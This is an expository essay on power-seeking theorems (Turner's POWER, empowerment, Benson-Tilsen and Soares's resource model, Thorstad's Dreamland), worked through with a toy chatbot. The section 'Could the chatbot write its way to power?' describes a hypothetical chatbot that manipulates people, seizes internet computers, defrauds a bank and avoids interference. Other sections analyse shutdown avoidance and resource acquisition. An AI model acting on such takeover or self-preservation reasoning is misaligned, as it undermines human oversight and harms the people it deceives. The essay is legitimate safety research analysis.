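The result doesn't depend on uniform rewards or on γ = 1, because Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues applies to the chatbot in both directions. The relabeling changes the first symbol of each transcript and keeps the rest, so a becomes b, ab becomes bb, and aba becomes bba, while the empty transcript stays the same. Doing this twice restores every transcript, as the definition of a copy requires.

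The relabelling swaps everything the chatbot can do after writing a with everything it can do after writing b, so each branch contains a copy of the other. The conditions also hold, because the chatbot can't erase anything and so can't return to the empty transcript after writing either symbol, and it can reach a transcript that begins with a only by writing a first.

So for every γ from 0 to 1, a and b get equal votes in every orbit and have equal POWER.

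The orbit of a goal that assigns 1 to a single transcript and 0 to all the others is small enough to count. It has 15 members, one for each transcript, including the empty one and the unfinished ones. At γ = 1, four of these goals favour a, four favour b, and the other seven favour neither because they reward a transcript that the chatbot can only pass through. At γ = 0.9, passing through a rewarded transcript has some value, so seven goals favour a, seven favour b, and only the goal that rewards the empty transcript favours neither.

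Ofer's statement that POWER is equal in all states is true of an endless regular tree with γ below 1, because the tree ahead is the same from every state. In a finite tree like the chatbot's, it is true only of states at the same depth. The chatbot's POWER is 8/9 before it writes anything, 4/5 after one symbol, ⅔ after two and ½ after three. It loses POWER with every symbol because it uses up its choices, but it loses the same amount whichever symbol it writes. In that sense, Turner was right to tell Ofer that such an agent "can't gain or lose power".

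### Removing actions everywhere or only after one choice

The tie would remain even if the chatbot's tiny vocabulary grew to all 26 letters of the alphabet. The chatbot could then write 17,576 three-letter transcripts. Each first letter would leave 676 of them within reach, lead to a POWER of 676/677, and be optimal with probability 1/26.

Taking away the same 24 letters in every state brings back the original chatbot. Its POWER after the first symbol falls from almost 1 to 4/5, but the first symbols are still tied. The restriction doesn't have to be the same at every step. If the second symbol must always be the letter "a", each first symbol leaves two complete transcripts instead of four, and each first symbol is still optimal half the time. Uniform restrictions like these make the agent weaker without making one first symbol better for most goals.

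The result changes if the restriction depends on what the agent has done. Suppose the keyboard jams if the chatbot writes b first, so that both keys print a from then on. The chatbot still has two actions in every state, as the theory requires, but after b they have identical effects. Turner and colleagues call such actions equivalent. Now baa is the only complete transcript that begins with b, but all four that begin with a are still available.

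With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, each of the five remaining transcripts has the highest reward one time in five. Writing a is therefore optimal with probability 4/5, and writing b with probability 1/5. POWER is 4/5 after a and ½ after b. (The two figures of 4/5 agree by coincidence, since one is a probability and the other an average reward.)

The branch that begins with a contains a copy of the branch that begins with b, because we can swap b with a, ba with aa, and baa with aaa. The b branch can't contain a copy of the a branch, because it has only one complete transcript and the a branch has four. Most reward functions therefore favour a. A chatbot that gets the highest reward for baa should still write b, even though doing so jams its own keyboard.

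The longer the agent expects to write, the more lopsided the count becomes. For a chatbot that writes ten symbols, starting with "a" leaves 512 complete transcripts and starting with "b" leaves one, so starting with "a" is optimal with probability 512/513, or about 99.8%. Almost every goal gives this chatbot a reason to protect its keyboard, even though it has only two keys and never becomes any smarter.

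An action can have this effect even if it removes only some of the agent's later choices. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (2021), Turner considered an agent that flips pixels on a screen, with goals that rank whole histories of what the agent sees. If flipping the first pixel limits the agent to flipping the first two pixels from then on, most of these goals favour flipping the second pixel instead. With ten pixels and five steps left, for example, the unrestricted agent could produce 100,000 histories and the restricted one only 32.

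The number of actions and the security of the agent's influence can therefore vary independently:

| | The agent's influence is fixed | The agent can lose influence through its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Three-symbol chatbot: a and b are tied | Pac-Man: most goals favour escaping the ghost |
| Many actions | Ofer's chatbot, which can emit any string: all first strings are tied | Agent with many pixels to flip: most goals favour the flip that keeps the others available |

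The entries on the left also depend on different action sequences leading to different states, while those on the right depend on the agent's choices affecting how much influence it keeps. If the keyboard jammed after the first symbol no matter which key the chatbot pressed, the tie would return.

### Could the chatbot write its way to power?

When Turner first said that nothing was useful for most goals in this setting, Ofer replied that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering with its plan. The objection is natural, since text can have large effects in the real world.

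Turner answered that the instrumental convergence thesis describes a pattern across environments and goals, and that one has to show why it applies to a given environment. He said more capability wouldn't help, because there's "nothing more 'capable' than an optimal policy".

He also thought that Ofer had changed the model. In the original example, the state was the text of a conversation, so money and computers outside the conversation weren't included and had no effect on which text could come next. A modeller can add them, but must then recalculate POWER for the new model. If the new model also lets people shut the chatbot off, its graph is no longer a regular tree, and Ofer's claim that POWER is equal everywhere no longer applies.

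This answers the original example well, but not the version in which strings appear by magic. In that version, Ofer said, the state could record the position of every atom in an Earth-like world and the graph could still be a regular tree. The model includes resources, and the agent's text can move them around.

Ofer supposed that this agent's goal was to maximise the amount the customer pays, possibly over a long time. He imagined a string that makes the customer start a process that takes over most of the computers on the internet. The process then manipulates most people on earth so that nobody interferes, and maximises whatever counts as a payment. If such a string exists, he argued, any optimal policy will either use it or use other strings that earn at least as much.

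Turner objected that this is true of any string. An optimal policy will also either use "good morning" or do at least as well without it. Ofer agreed but thought his point still held. The conditional is indeed trivial on its own. Ofer's example also needs the premise that taking over the world's computers would bring in far more payments than ordinary salesmanship, and given that premise, his agent does have a reason to seize them. Turner had already accepted that optimal policies for this particular goal might be very complicated, but he was asking why most goals would favour the same strings.

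The three-symbol chatbot illustrates the difference between the two claims. Suppose again that bab leads to a takeover and aab leads to the sale of a toaster. A goal that assigns 1 to bab and 0 to everything else makes the takeover optimal. Its orbit also contains a goal that assigns 1 to aab and 0 to everything else, which makes selling the toaster optimal. Turner's count gives the two goals equal weight, no matter how much more money a takeover would bring in.

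Turner also asked how humans could interfere with an agent whose strings appear by magic. Ofer described a process that hacks a bank and makes it look as though trillions of dollars are arriving at the chatbot's company. Someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system, which stops the payments even though the agent can still write.

In the regular tree, the state that the agent's strings lead to already includes this employee's reaction. An agent that wants the payments to continue has reason to choose strings that get past the bank, while an agent with another goal may do best if the bank catches the fraud at once. The possibility of interference therefore matters a great deal to Ofer's agent, but it doesn't shift the count across all goals in either direction.

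Ofer did not dispute that count. He said he was making no claim about most reward functions, and that one can design a goal that favours any given set of branches. He used "instrumental convergence" to mean Bostrom's informal thesis about "a wide range of final goals", and he doubted that a reward function picked uniformly from all possible ones was very relevant to the AI systems people would build.

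## What changes when the agent can be cut off or can gain new means?

If one of the chatbot's choices can end or extend its influence, its first symbols are no longer tied, and most goals favour the choice that leaves it able to do more. The chatbot still has the same two keys in every state, so its action set stays fixed and only its influence can change.

### A conversation that b can end

Suppose that writing b first closes the conversation for good. The chatbot can still press both keys, but neither has any effect, and the world stays in a single final state, "closed". If the chatbot writes a first, a later b is an ordinary symbol. There are therefore five possible final states: aaa, aab, aba, abb and closed.

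With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, each of the five outcomes has a 1/5 chance of having the highest reward. Writing a is therefore optimal with probability 4/5, and writing b with probability 1/5. POWER is 4/5 after a, the expected maximum of four draws, and 1/2 after b, the expected value of one draw.

The figures are the same as for the jammed keyboard, because at γ = 1 only the endings matter, and in both cases four endings remain after a and one after b. But the timing differs, so a different theorem applies. With the jammed keyboard, the chatbot passed through b and ba on its way to baa, which matched a, aa and aaa step by step. The closed conversation reaches its ending after one step. Proposition 6.9 requires the a branch to contain a copy of the b branch at every γ, and no continuation after a reaches its ending that quickly, so the proposition doesn't apply.

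Corollary 6.14 does apply. The chatbot can reach and stay in "closed", and it can also reach and stay in aaa, so for most reward functions at γ = 1, ending up somewhere other than "closed" is at least as good. The reverse inequality fails because the chatbot can also stay in a third state, aab. It can reach "closed" only by writing b first, so most goals favour a. Proposition 6.12 of Turner and colleagues is a matching result for POWER at γ = 1. If the long-run outcomes available from one state contain a copy of the undominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

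Below γ = 1, the claim about most reward functions can be false. The model's nine states are the empty transcript, a, aa, ab, the four complete transcripts and "closed". If two states have a reward of −100, one has a reward of −1 and the other six have a reward of 0, there are 252 possible reward functions. By average reward, 84 of them favour a and none favours b, since at least one complete transcript always has a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, 92 favour b and 76 favour a, because closing the conversation avoids the unfinished transcripts that the chatbot would otherwise pass through, which can have a reward of −100.

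This goal is unusual in having a few terrible states and nothing to gain. With independent uniform rewards, a is still optimal more than half the time at every γ above 0. But the example shows that "most goals favour avoiding a cut-off" applies to patient agents, and that an impatient agent may have good reason to quit.

### Where Turner and Ofer agreed

The closed conversation is a case where Ofer accepted that POWER favours keeping one's influence. He pointed out that when an agent can lose its influence, the state graph is never a regular tree, however complex the environment, so his argument for equal POWER doesn't apply. In this example, the graph isn't a tree because the action sequences ba and bb lead to the same state. Ofer thought research on such environments could be very useful, and that many, but not all, real problems involve them. So he and Turner disagreed only about agents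 that can't be cut off.

The world can keep changing after a cut-off, unlike in a terminal state. The customer can close the window and get on with her day, which the chatbot can no longer affect. In the model, all of the chatbot's actions are equivalent from that point on, and its state has only one visit distribution. If her day ends in a lasting state that the chatbot could not have reached by writing a, that state replaces "closed", and the count at γ = 1 is the same.

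Suppose instead that writing b first only suspends the conversation until the customer comes back after lunch, and that the chatbot can then write two more symbols and reach four complete transcripts. At γ = 1 the two first symbols are tied again, because a finite wait does not affect a long-run average. A perfectly patient agent therefore has no general reason to avoid a shutdown that someone will reverse, if it can still bring about as much afterwards.

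### The computer that runs the agent

Turner and Ofer left open how to model what happens next when the computer running the agent is part of the world and is down. Ofer's magic strings only avoid the question. Turner agreed that it complicates matters. He was fairly confident that POWER would give sensible answers if the situation were modelled appropriately, but he didn't say how to do that. In the post above their exchange, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he had mentioned that a computer simulating Pac-Man might have a hardware failure, but judged such events not worth modelling over the timescales of training.

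A transition function takes a state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next states. This creates a difficulty if the state records the position of every atom on earth, because it then includes the atoms of the computer, and the laws of physics largely determine what text the computer will produce next. The function must still return probabilities for every text the agent might choose, including texts that the computer in that state would never produce. For example, it must return probabilities for the text "good morning" even when the computer is off and produces no text.

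The simplest fix is to make all actions equivalent whenever the computer is off. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) suggest something similar for their own model. Once certain parts of the world enter certain states, the agent can take only actions that have no effect, which represents its death. To represent computing power, they suggest letting the agent's actions have an effect only once every hundred turns by default, and more often once it has acquired certain resources. They call these solutions "somewhat ad hoc" and would prefer to model the agent as part of its environment, though they say it isn't clear how to do that.

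Even if the repair is ad hoc, it can represent a good deal, including a change to the agent's goal. Suppose that someone reprograms the computer so that it writes nothing but advertisements. A modeller can represent this by giving every action the effect of writing an advertisement. The agent then loses its influence over the original goal, just as if someone had unplugged the machine. Goal preservation, which was not an issue for an agent outside its world, therefore becomes relevant again as one case of avoiding a cut-off.

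The repair can't represent a machine with limited ability to compute. In an MDP, computing an optimal policy takes no effort, whereas a real computer has to work out its next message with the hardware it has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar simplification, which they say makes their agent more or less omniscient. They suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or learning hard-to-compute logical truths.

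### Resources that make more actions possible

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were mainly interested in agents that can gain new means. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. The resources Rᵢ that it assigns to region i determine the set Aᵢ(Rᵢ) of actions it can take there. Actions can use up, preserve or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the best feasible sequence of actions.

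Theorem 2 concerns an agent that doesn't care what happens in region h. Let u be the most value the agent can achieve in the other regions without resources from h. If the agent can extract resources from h without any permanent loss, and these resources make possible a plan elsewhere worth more than u, then every optimal strategy extracts something from h. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about h, as long as the plan's value exceeds u by more than the state of h could ever matter to the agent.

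They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which scrambles it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent's home region starts as 000 and another region, h, starts as 111. Without h, the agent can only burn one home bit and use the energy to flip another, which leaves a single 1 at home. If it burns all three bits in h, it can flip all three home bits. An agent that doesn't care about h will therefore burn all of it. It would do so even if it valued each 1 in h a quarter as much as a 1 at home. Burning all of h would then be worth 3, compared with 1.75 for leaving h alone and 2.5 for the best compromise, which is to burn one bit in h and one at home to flip the other two home bits.

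Fixed influence removes the assumption that available actions depend on resources. If resources never change what the agent can bring about, Aᵢ(R) is effectively the same set for every R, and the agent can do everything without the resources from h that it could do with them. Its best plan without them is then the best plan overall, so no plan can beat u and the conditions of Theorems 2 and 3 are never met. In the Bit Universe, this would amount to letting the agent flip bits without using any resources. The agent would set its home bits to 1 and have no use for h. It might still burn the bits in h, since it doesn't care about them, but it would do equally well to leave them alone.

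These theorems address resource acquisition when influence isn't fixed, which Turner and colleagues only conjectured about. However, the model assumes much of what makes resources attractive. Extra resources never reduce the agent's freedom of action, and regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so people living in region h cannot retaliate elsewhere. The theorems also concern one utility function at a time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they don't count the goals that create this incentive, and whether a resource helps depends on the goal. Their result is a plausible reason to expect convergence in worlds where many plans need the same inputs.

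### How text can make later text more effective

In the resource model, the list of available actions grows, while a chatbot's list stays the same. This difference mostly comes from how the modeller chooses to describe actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing space travel by giving the agent only ineffective actions in distant regions until it has spent the resources needed to get there. A modeller can treat text similarly by letting the agent write any string at any time and making the effect depend on what the agent has already obtained.

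An agent can gain influence without gaining any new actions. If a chatbot writes "sell all the shares" to a stranger, nothing happens, but a broker will act on the same words if an earlier message has persuaded the owner to give the chatbot authority over the account. Similarly, entering a password lets the agent use commands that the computer would otherwise have rejected. Hiring an assistant who checks for new instructions every morning also gives the agent's later messages an effect they wouldn't otherwise have had.

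Money can also keep an agent running. Suppose the three-symbol chatbot runs on a prepaid account with enough credit for three symbols. The customer pays only if it writes a first, and her payment covers two extra symbols. The chatbot can write four more symbols after a, giving 16 possible complete transcripts, but only two more after b, giving four. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, a is optimal with probability 16/20, or 4/5. POWER is 16/17 after a and 4/5 after b.

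The probability is the same as in the closed conversation because the ratio of endings is again four to one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists self-preservation and resources as separate candidates for convergent goals. Turner's theorems, however, represent both avoiding a loss and making a gain as one branch having more outcomes than another. Theorem 6.13 covers the prepaid account because the 16 endings after *a* contain a copy of the four after *b*.

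Such gains are limited, because a chatbot with two keys and k symbols left can choose among at most 2ᵏ endings in a world without chance events, however rich or well connected it becomes. In Ofer's tree, the agent is always at this limit because every sequence of strings already leads to a different state. By this count, money can help only an agent that would otherwise be cut off or whose different messages would otherwise lead to the same ending.

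The limit is on the number of outcomes, not their size. A string that moves ten million dollars and one that moves ten dollars each lead to one state, so counting goals gives them the same weight. Ofer's salesperson would give more weight to the larger transfer.

### Measuring influence without goals

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of influence that doesn't refer to rewards. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle of wine, because it is good to be prepared.

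Imagine that an agent uses its next n actions to send a message to its own sensors. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that it could reliably send:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the sequence of the next n actions from state s, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing S′ reduces uncertainty about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A. If each action sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

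In the closed conversation, the chatbot can produce four different transcripts by writing two more symbols after a, so its empowerment over two steps is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After b, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because only one transcript is possible whatever it does. Salge and colleagues write that "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death", and in this sense the chatbot is dead after b, even though it can still press both keys.

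| First symbol | Endings within reach | POWER at γ = 1 | Empowerment over the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, original chatbot | 4 | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| a, when b closes the conversation | 4 | 4/5 | 2 bits |
| b, when b closes the conversation | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| a, when a pays for two extra symbols | 16 | 16/17 | 4 bits |

Empowerment distinguishes having many actions from having influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one action has a different effect, empowerment rises to one bit, the same as for an agent with only two actions, each with a different effect. Choosing among the 100 actions with equal probability would convey much less than a bit, because the agent would rarely pick the exceptional one. But empowerment is calculated with the action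 probabilities that convey the most information, so the 98 redundant actions make no difference.

Empowerment and POWER can disagree, even though the table makes them look like the same measure on different scales. This is partly because empowerment depends on the number of steps n. For example, suppose a courier can travel from a depot to either of two towns and must return to the depot on the next step. Starting from the depot, the courier can be in either of two places after an odd number of steps but in only one after an even number, so empowerment keeps alternating between 1 bit and 0 as n grows. With uniform rewards, the depot's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues raise this kind of case as an objection to empowerment.

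They also object that empowerment, the standard measure, depends only on the state after n steps. Suppose a passenger chooses tea or coffee now and a train or a bus later, and the later state doesn't record the drink. In one version, the two choices are independent. In another, tea commits the passenger to the train and coffee to the bus. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions, whether n is 1 or 2, but POWER is higher when the choices are independent, because a passenger who wants tea and the bus can have both.

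Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring how much the actions reveal about the whole path could fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of that kind, which gives the passenger 2 bits in the independent version and 1 bit in the other. If an interaction ends early, the paper treats the final state as repeating for the rest of the period. The closed conversation therefore counts as a single path, and b again leaves the chatbot with 0 bits.

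Empowerment also counts only effects that the agent can sense. If the chatbot's messages keep changing the world but it can no longer observe any of the results, its empowerment is zero. This case doesn't arise for POWER, which is defined for MDPs, where the agent observes the true state.

POWER differs from empowerment most in that it depends on goals. If every goal under consideration gives its highest reward to "closed", then b leads to more POWER than a, although b still leads to zero empowerment. An agent that maximised empowerment would always write a, whereas an optimal agent would write b for one goal in five when the rewards are independent and uniform and γ = 1. Salge and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek out a desired state that has low empowerment.

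Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study an assistant meant to increase a human's power. They show that if the assistant maximises empowerment, it can choose an interface with enormous influence over details irrelevant to any of the human's possible goals, even when another interface would let the human achieve every one of them. They also simulated random one-step environments and compared empowerment with measures of how well the human could achieve each goal and how much an observer could learn about the goal. The three measures were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

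POWER has the same problem if each state's reward is drawn independently. Suppose that after b, the chatbot's last two symbols only decide which of four blank sheets an abandoned printer feeds out. Empowerment is 2 bits, and POWER with uniform rewards at γ = 1 is 4/5, the same as if the symbols had mattered. If the four sheets have the same reward under every goal, POWER falls to ½. Empowerment can be corrected in a similar way through the choice of sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the sensor to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. With a sensor that ignores the printer, the chatbot's empowerment after b is zero.

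## Does the answer depend on how the state of the world is described?

The abandoned printer gave the chatbot four outcomes only because the state recorded which sheet came out. Ofer generalised from cases like this, objecting that adding a harmless record of the agent's actions to the state turns every environment into a regular tree. Most goals then no longer favour keeping one's influence, even though nothing that matters has changed. Turner accepted the calculation and concluded that instrumental convergence is absent from such a model. Ofer thought the result showed a flaw in counting goals this way.

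### A blog that nobody reads

Ofer's first example was a student who could go to college at once or take a gap year. In a comment that Turner quotes in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Ofer supposed that the student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and that the modeller includes the blog in the state. Two lives that would otherwise have ended in the same state now end in different ones, because the blog's contents differ. The branches never rejoin, so the state graph is a regular tree.

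Ofer later generalized the example to any environment with a fixed action set, however complex, by adding an "action logger" that records each action and affects nothing else. Different action sequences produce different logs, so they always lead to different states. He thought it made no sense that such a device could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying.

The result for the closed conversation changes if the state includes a log of keystrokes that keeps running after the customer has gone. Without the log, a led to four final states and b to one, so a was optimal with probability 4/5. With it, the chatbot's last two keystrokes still have no effect on the customer, but the log records them, so "closed" splits into four final states, with the logs baa, bab, bba and bbb. Each first symbol now leads to four final states. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, each is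 optimal with probability 1/2, and POWER is 4/5 after either. The graph is now the same as that of the original chatbot, whose conversation could not be closed.

Adding the log doesn't change the customer's experience, but it allows more goals. A reward function has to give "closed" a single number without the log, but with the log it can give 1 to the log bab and 0 to everything else. A chatbot with that goal should close the conversation and then press a and b with nobody there. Goals that ignore the log still favour a four times in five, but they are a small part of all the goals the larger model allows.

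Turner made a similar point by challenging Ofer to write a reward function over ordinary Pac-Man game states for which an optimal policy, at a discount rate close to 1, starts by circling the level anticlockwise. He said that such functions provably exist but seem hard to specify. With an action log the task is trivial, because the reward function can give 1 to every state whose log begins with those moves and 0 to all others. A log makes it easy to reward any sequence of actions, including those that end with the agent's death.

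Ofer replied that every environment has goals that favour nothing in particular, such as a reward function that gives all states the same number. He also doubted that a log could affect what most goals favour when it is only a tiny part of the environment. But under Turner's way of counting, the log's share of the environment doesn't matter, because two logged keystrokes turn "closed" into four states whether the rest of the state describes one customer or every atom on earth.

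### Turner's argument that the encodings fix the model

Turner first responded to the blog by arguing that strange modelling choices can make POWER give strange results, and that his conclusions hold under many reasonable ones. Ofer answered that the modeller need not do anything strange, because if the state includes the location of every atom, different action sequences will lead to different states.

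Turner then wrote his post to argue that modellers have much less freedom than the objection assumes. He said he had once believed the opposite himself. In his example of a state graph with one resting place in one direction and three in the other, someone could imagine that the single resting place is really a million states that happen to look alike to us. Optimal policies would then tend to go there. In the same spirit, someone could say that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost leads to 5 googolplex different states. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.)

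His answer starts from how engineers build an agent. They choose the policy's inputs, such as camera images or game screens, and connect its outputs to something, such as motors or the program that runs Pac-Man. These choices are the state and action encodings. The real world then determines which input follows each action. If the next input depends only on the current input and action, the encodings and the dynamics together define an MDP, and the modeller has only the reward left to choose.

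On this view, the statement about the ghost means that a particular machine's inputs distinguish 5 googolplex versions of "game over", and that a reward function could in theory value each one differently. Turner calls this claim "both falsifiable and false". He adds that if it were true, optimal policies really would tend to make the machine die immediately, because death would give it so many choices.

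The word "choices" matters because extra states make an action more likely to be optimal only if the agent can select among them. Suppose that "closed" splits into two states according to whether it is raining when the customer leaves, with equal odds. The chatbot can't influence the weather, so writing b is now worth the average of two random rewards, and an average is less likely than a single draw to exceed all the other rewards. The probability that b is optimal falls from 20% to about 13%. With more and more equally likely kinds of weather, it would fall towards 1/16. The log has the opposite effect because the agent determines every entry.

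Under Turner's argument, whether the blog is part of the agent's state is a question of fact. If the blog sits on a server and never reaches the agent as input, it isn't part of the state. But some agents, such as Ofer's salesperson chatbot, receive a record of their own actions. If the software keeps adding the chatbot's messages to its input after the customer closes the window, that log is part of the encoding, and the model in which a and b are tied is correct for that chatbot. If the software stops adding them when the window closes, the model with a single "closed" state is correct.

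So the argument about encodings rules out imaginary logs but not real ones. Turner didn't think this was a problem. He told Ofer that the encodings determine which reward functions anyone can express, and that it makes sense for the theory to reflect that.

### Is the choice of interface subjective?

A commenter named Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but not his reasons. He accepted that the world more or less determines the MDP once someone has chosen the interface between agent and environment. But he said this only moves the subjective step to the choice of interface.

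His example was a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and "live-happily-ever-after". All the futures in which Pac-Man survives are one state, so escaping the ghost leads to no more resting places than being caught, and escaping no longer counts as seeking power. The same happens with the chatbot if its state records only whether the conversation is open. Then a and b each lead to one ending, and the probability is 1/2 again. So a description can remove the result by being either too coarse or too fine.

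Adam suggested that practical needs rule out both extremes. People want models that are simple enough to use, which counts against the blog, and they want agents that perform well, which counts against a Pac-Man that can't tell one surviving position from another. He thought the acceptable encodings would mostly resemble each other, probably closely enough to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking, though he didn't think any one of them was the true one.

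Turner replied that which architecture people use is an empirical question. He wanted to predict whether optimal policies would seek power in the MDPs of agents that people actually build, and he set out how to do it:

1. Consider the underlying environment.
2. Consider the different state and action encodings that engineers might give the agent.
3. For each encoding, fix a distribution of reward functions that reflects the goals one expects the agent to have.
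4. See what the theory predicts.

Someone who objects that "the MDP has a different model" must then either disagree about the environment's dynamics or claim that engineers will supply a different encoding. Uncertainty about the encoding is ordinary uncertainty about what people will build.

Adam also worried that checking a claim like the one about the ghost would mean running optimal agents to see whether they sought power, which could be disastrous. Turner said nobody would have to run anything, because the claim can be checked from the dynamics and the encodings alone.

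The two positions are compatible. Designers choose the interface, as Adam says, and their choice is then a fact about the machine, as Turner says. How much the choice matters is still an open question. Turner thought it plausible that the encoding would make little difference to the predictions in practice, but he did not claim that it would. In the chatbot's case it makes a large difference. Adam's balance between simplicity and performance is a reason to expect extreme encodings to be rare, but neither of them offered evidence about the encodings that engineers use.

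Adam thought his argument was stronger for partially observable environments, where designers also decide how much of the world the agent sees. Turner believed his own point also applied to such environments.

### The security camera

Ofer asked why Turner treated the action log as a special object. He gave the example of a robot in a room with a security camera, where the recorded video is part of the state. The video plays the same role in the argument as the log, and security cameras are ordinary objects.

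Turner answered that the camera and the log differ once the agent is dead. If someone blows up the robot, its choices no longer affect the video or anything else, so the normal reasons for avoiding death apply. The log is assumed to keep recording the agent's choices after its death, which Turner described as writing "supernaturally" into the environment.

The three-symbol chatbot supports his claim. Suppose that writing b first still closes the conversation, but that the customer remembers only the last symbol she received, and that the state contains only her memory and the number of symbols so far. A conversation that starts with a can end with her remembering a or b, so a leads to two endings, while b leads only to "closed". Adding a camera that films the keyboard until the conversation closes raises the number of endings after a to four, because the footage distinguishes sequences that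 her memory doesn't, such as aaa and aba. If the camera keeps filming the keys after the conversation closes, b also leads to four endings.

| What the state records | Endings after a | Endings after b | Probability that a is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the conversation is open | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The last symbol the customer remembers | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Every keystroke until the conversation closes | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
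| Every keystroke, including those after it closes | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

These figures again assume independent uniform rewards and γ = 1. If the record stops when the agent loses its influence, more goals favour a, because such a record multiplies the outcomes available to an agent that is still active. A tie occurs only if the record continues after that point.

Ofer's next version tried to avoid the supernatural element. He supposed that the logger can always detect which action the agent chooses. He replaced the dead agent with a robot whose actuators are in a box and can't influence anything outside it. He said this is functionally equivalent to being dead if the box is a small enough part of the environment.

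Turner replied that structure matters here, not size. The logged model's state divides neatly into the action history and the rest of the world, which isn't generally true of other parts of an environment. He called the camera example interesting but had already decided not to spend more time on the discussion.

The box example is harder to dismiss than the log example, because a robot arm in a box can still move, and each position of the arm is a real state of the world. If the robot can bring about as many different states inside the box as it could outside, and in matching patterns, then most goals give it no reason to stay out of the box. Yet most people would say that a robot in a box has lost nearly all its power.

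### What reversible physics preserves

In his last reply, Ofer argued that his objection works without a separate log, as long as someone could in principle infer the agent's complete action history from each state it can reach. He claimed that this is true of any deterministic, time-reversible environment, except where several actions would have produced the same change of state.

Frictionless billiard balls are a standard example of time-reversible dynamics. From the present position and velocity of every ball, a physicist can calculate where the balls were a minute ago. If the whole world is like this, the present state determines the past, so it contains a log of past actions even if nobody explicitly added one.

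Ofer's claim needs a strict sense of "time-reversible", in which each state could have come from only one earlier state, whatever the agent did. A dial with one button that turns it up a notch and another that turns it down doesn't meet this condition if the state is just the dial's reading. A user can undo every press, but can't tell from the reading whether they pressed up and then down or down and then up. The order could probably be worked out from a description of every atom in the room, because each press also warms a spring and stirs the air. Ofer's claim is therefore plausible for a world described in that much detail, but false for many simpler models in which every step can be undone.

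His exception for actions that produce the same change matters because once an agent has been destroyed, all its possible actions have the same effect, namely none. Reversible physics preserves a trace of everything the agent did before that point, but afterwards there is nothing more to preserve. Reversible physics therefore doesn't produce a tie, just like the camera that stops filming.

A tie requires the agent's outputs to still have some effect. Suppose that after the customer leaves, the chatbot's messages go into a folder that nobody opens. Each message still changes a disk, so in a detailed enough model the chatbot has as many futures as before. If someone unplugs the computer instead, the chatbot has only one future. A more detailed description can therefore remove the general reason to avoid being ignored or confined, but the reason to avoid destruction remains.

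These questions also arise in models other than MDPs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses finite decision trees, in which an arbitrary utility function ranks the final outcomes, whereas Turner's agents collect rewards from states along the way. Anyone who draws the closed conversation as a decision tree still has to decide whether b leads to one final outcome or four.

### Thorstad's Dreamland Problem

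Ofer's log happens to add harmless states to the model because of how the world is described. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers added such states on purpose, to test whether the threat in Turner's theorems is durable, meaning that people couldn't easily fix it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he had already asked whether the threat in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model is durable. One fix he suggested there was to weight each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be morally catastrophic.

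For Turner's theorems, Thorstad's fix is to take the map with three exits and replace the pit, which represents shutdown, with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. The same theorem that showed most reward functions favour the right exit over the pit now shows that most favour Dreamland over either set of rooms, at every discount rate. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them, because one can match the passage and two can match the rooms.

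With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, a Dreamland with three states raises the probability that the exit is optimal from about 24% to about 49%. A Dreamland with a hundred states raises it to about 97%. The chatbot with the log also has a small Dreamland behind b, with four endings that differ only in keystrokes nobody receives.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then the threat isn't durable, because designers could deal with it by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he argues that it gives up the style of counting that led to shutdown avoidance. If a large network of states is no more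 attractive than a single state, little follows from shutdown being a single state.

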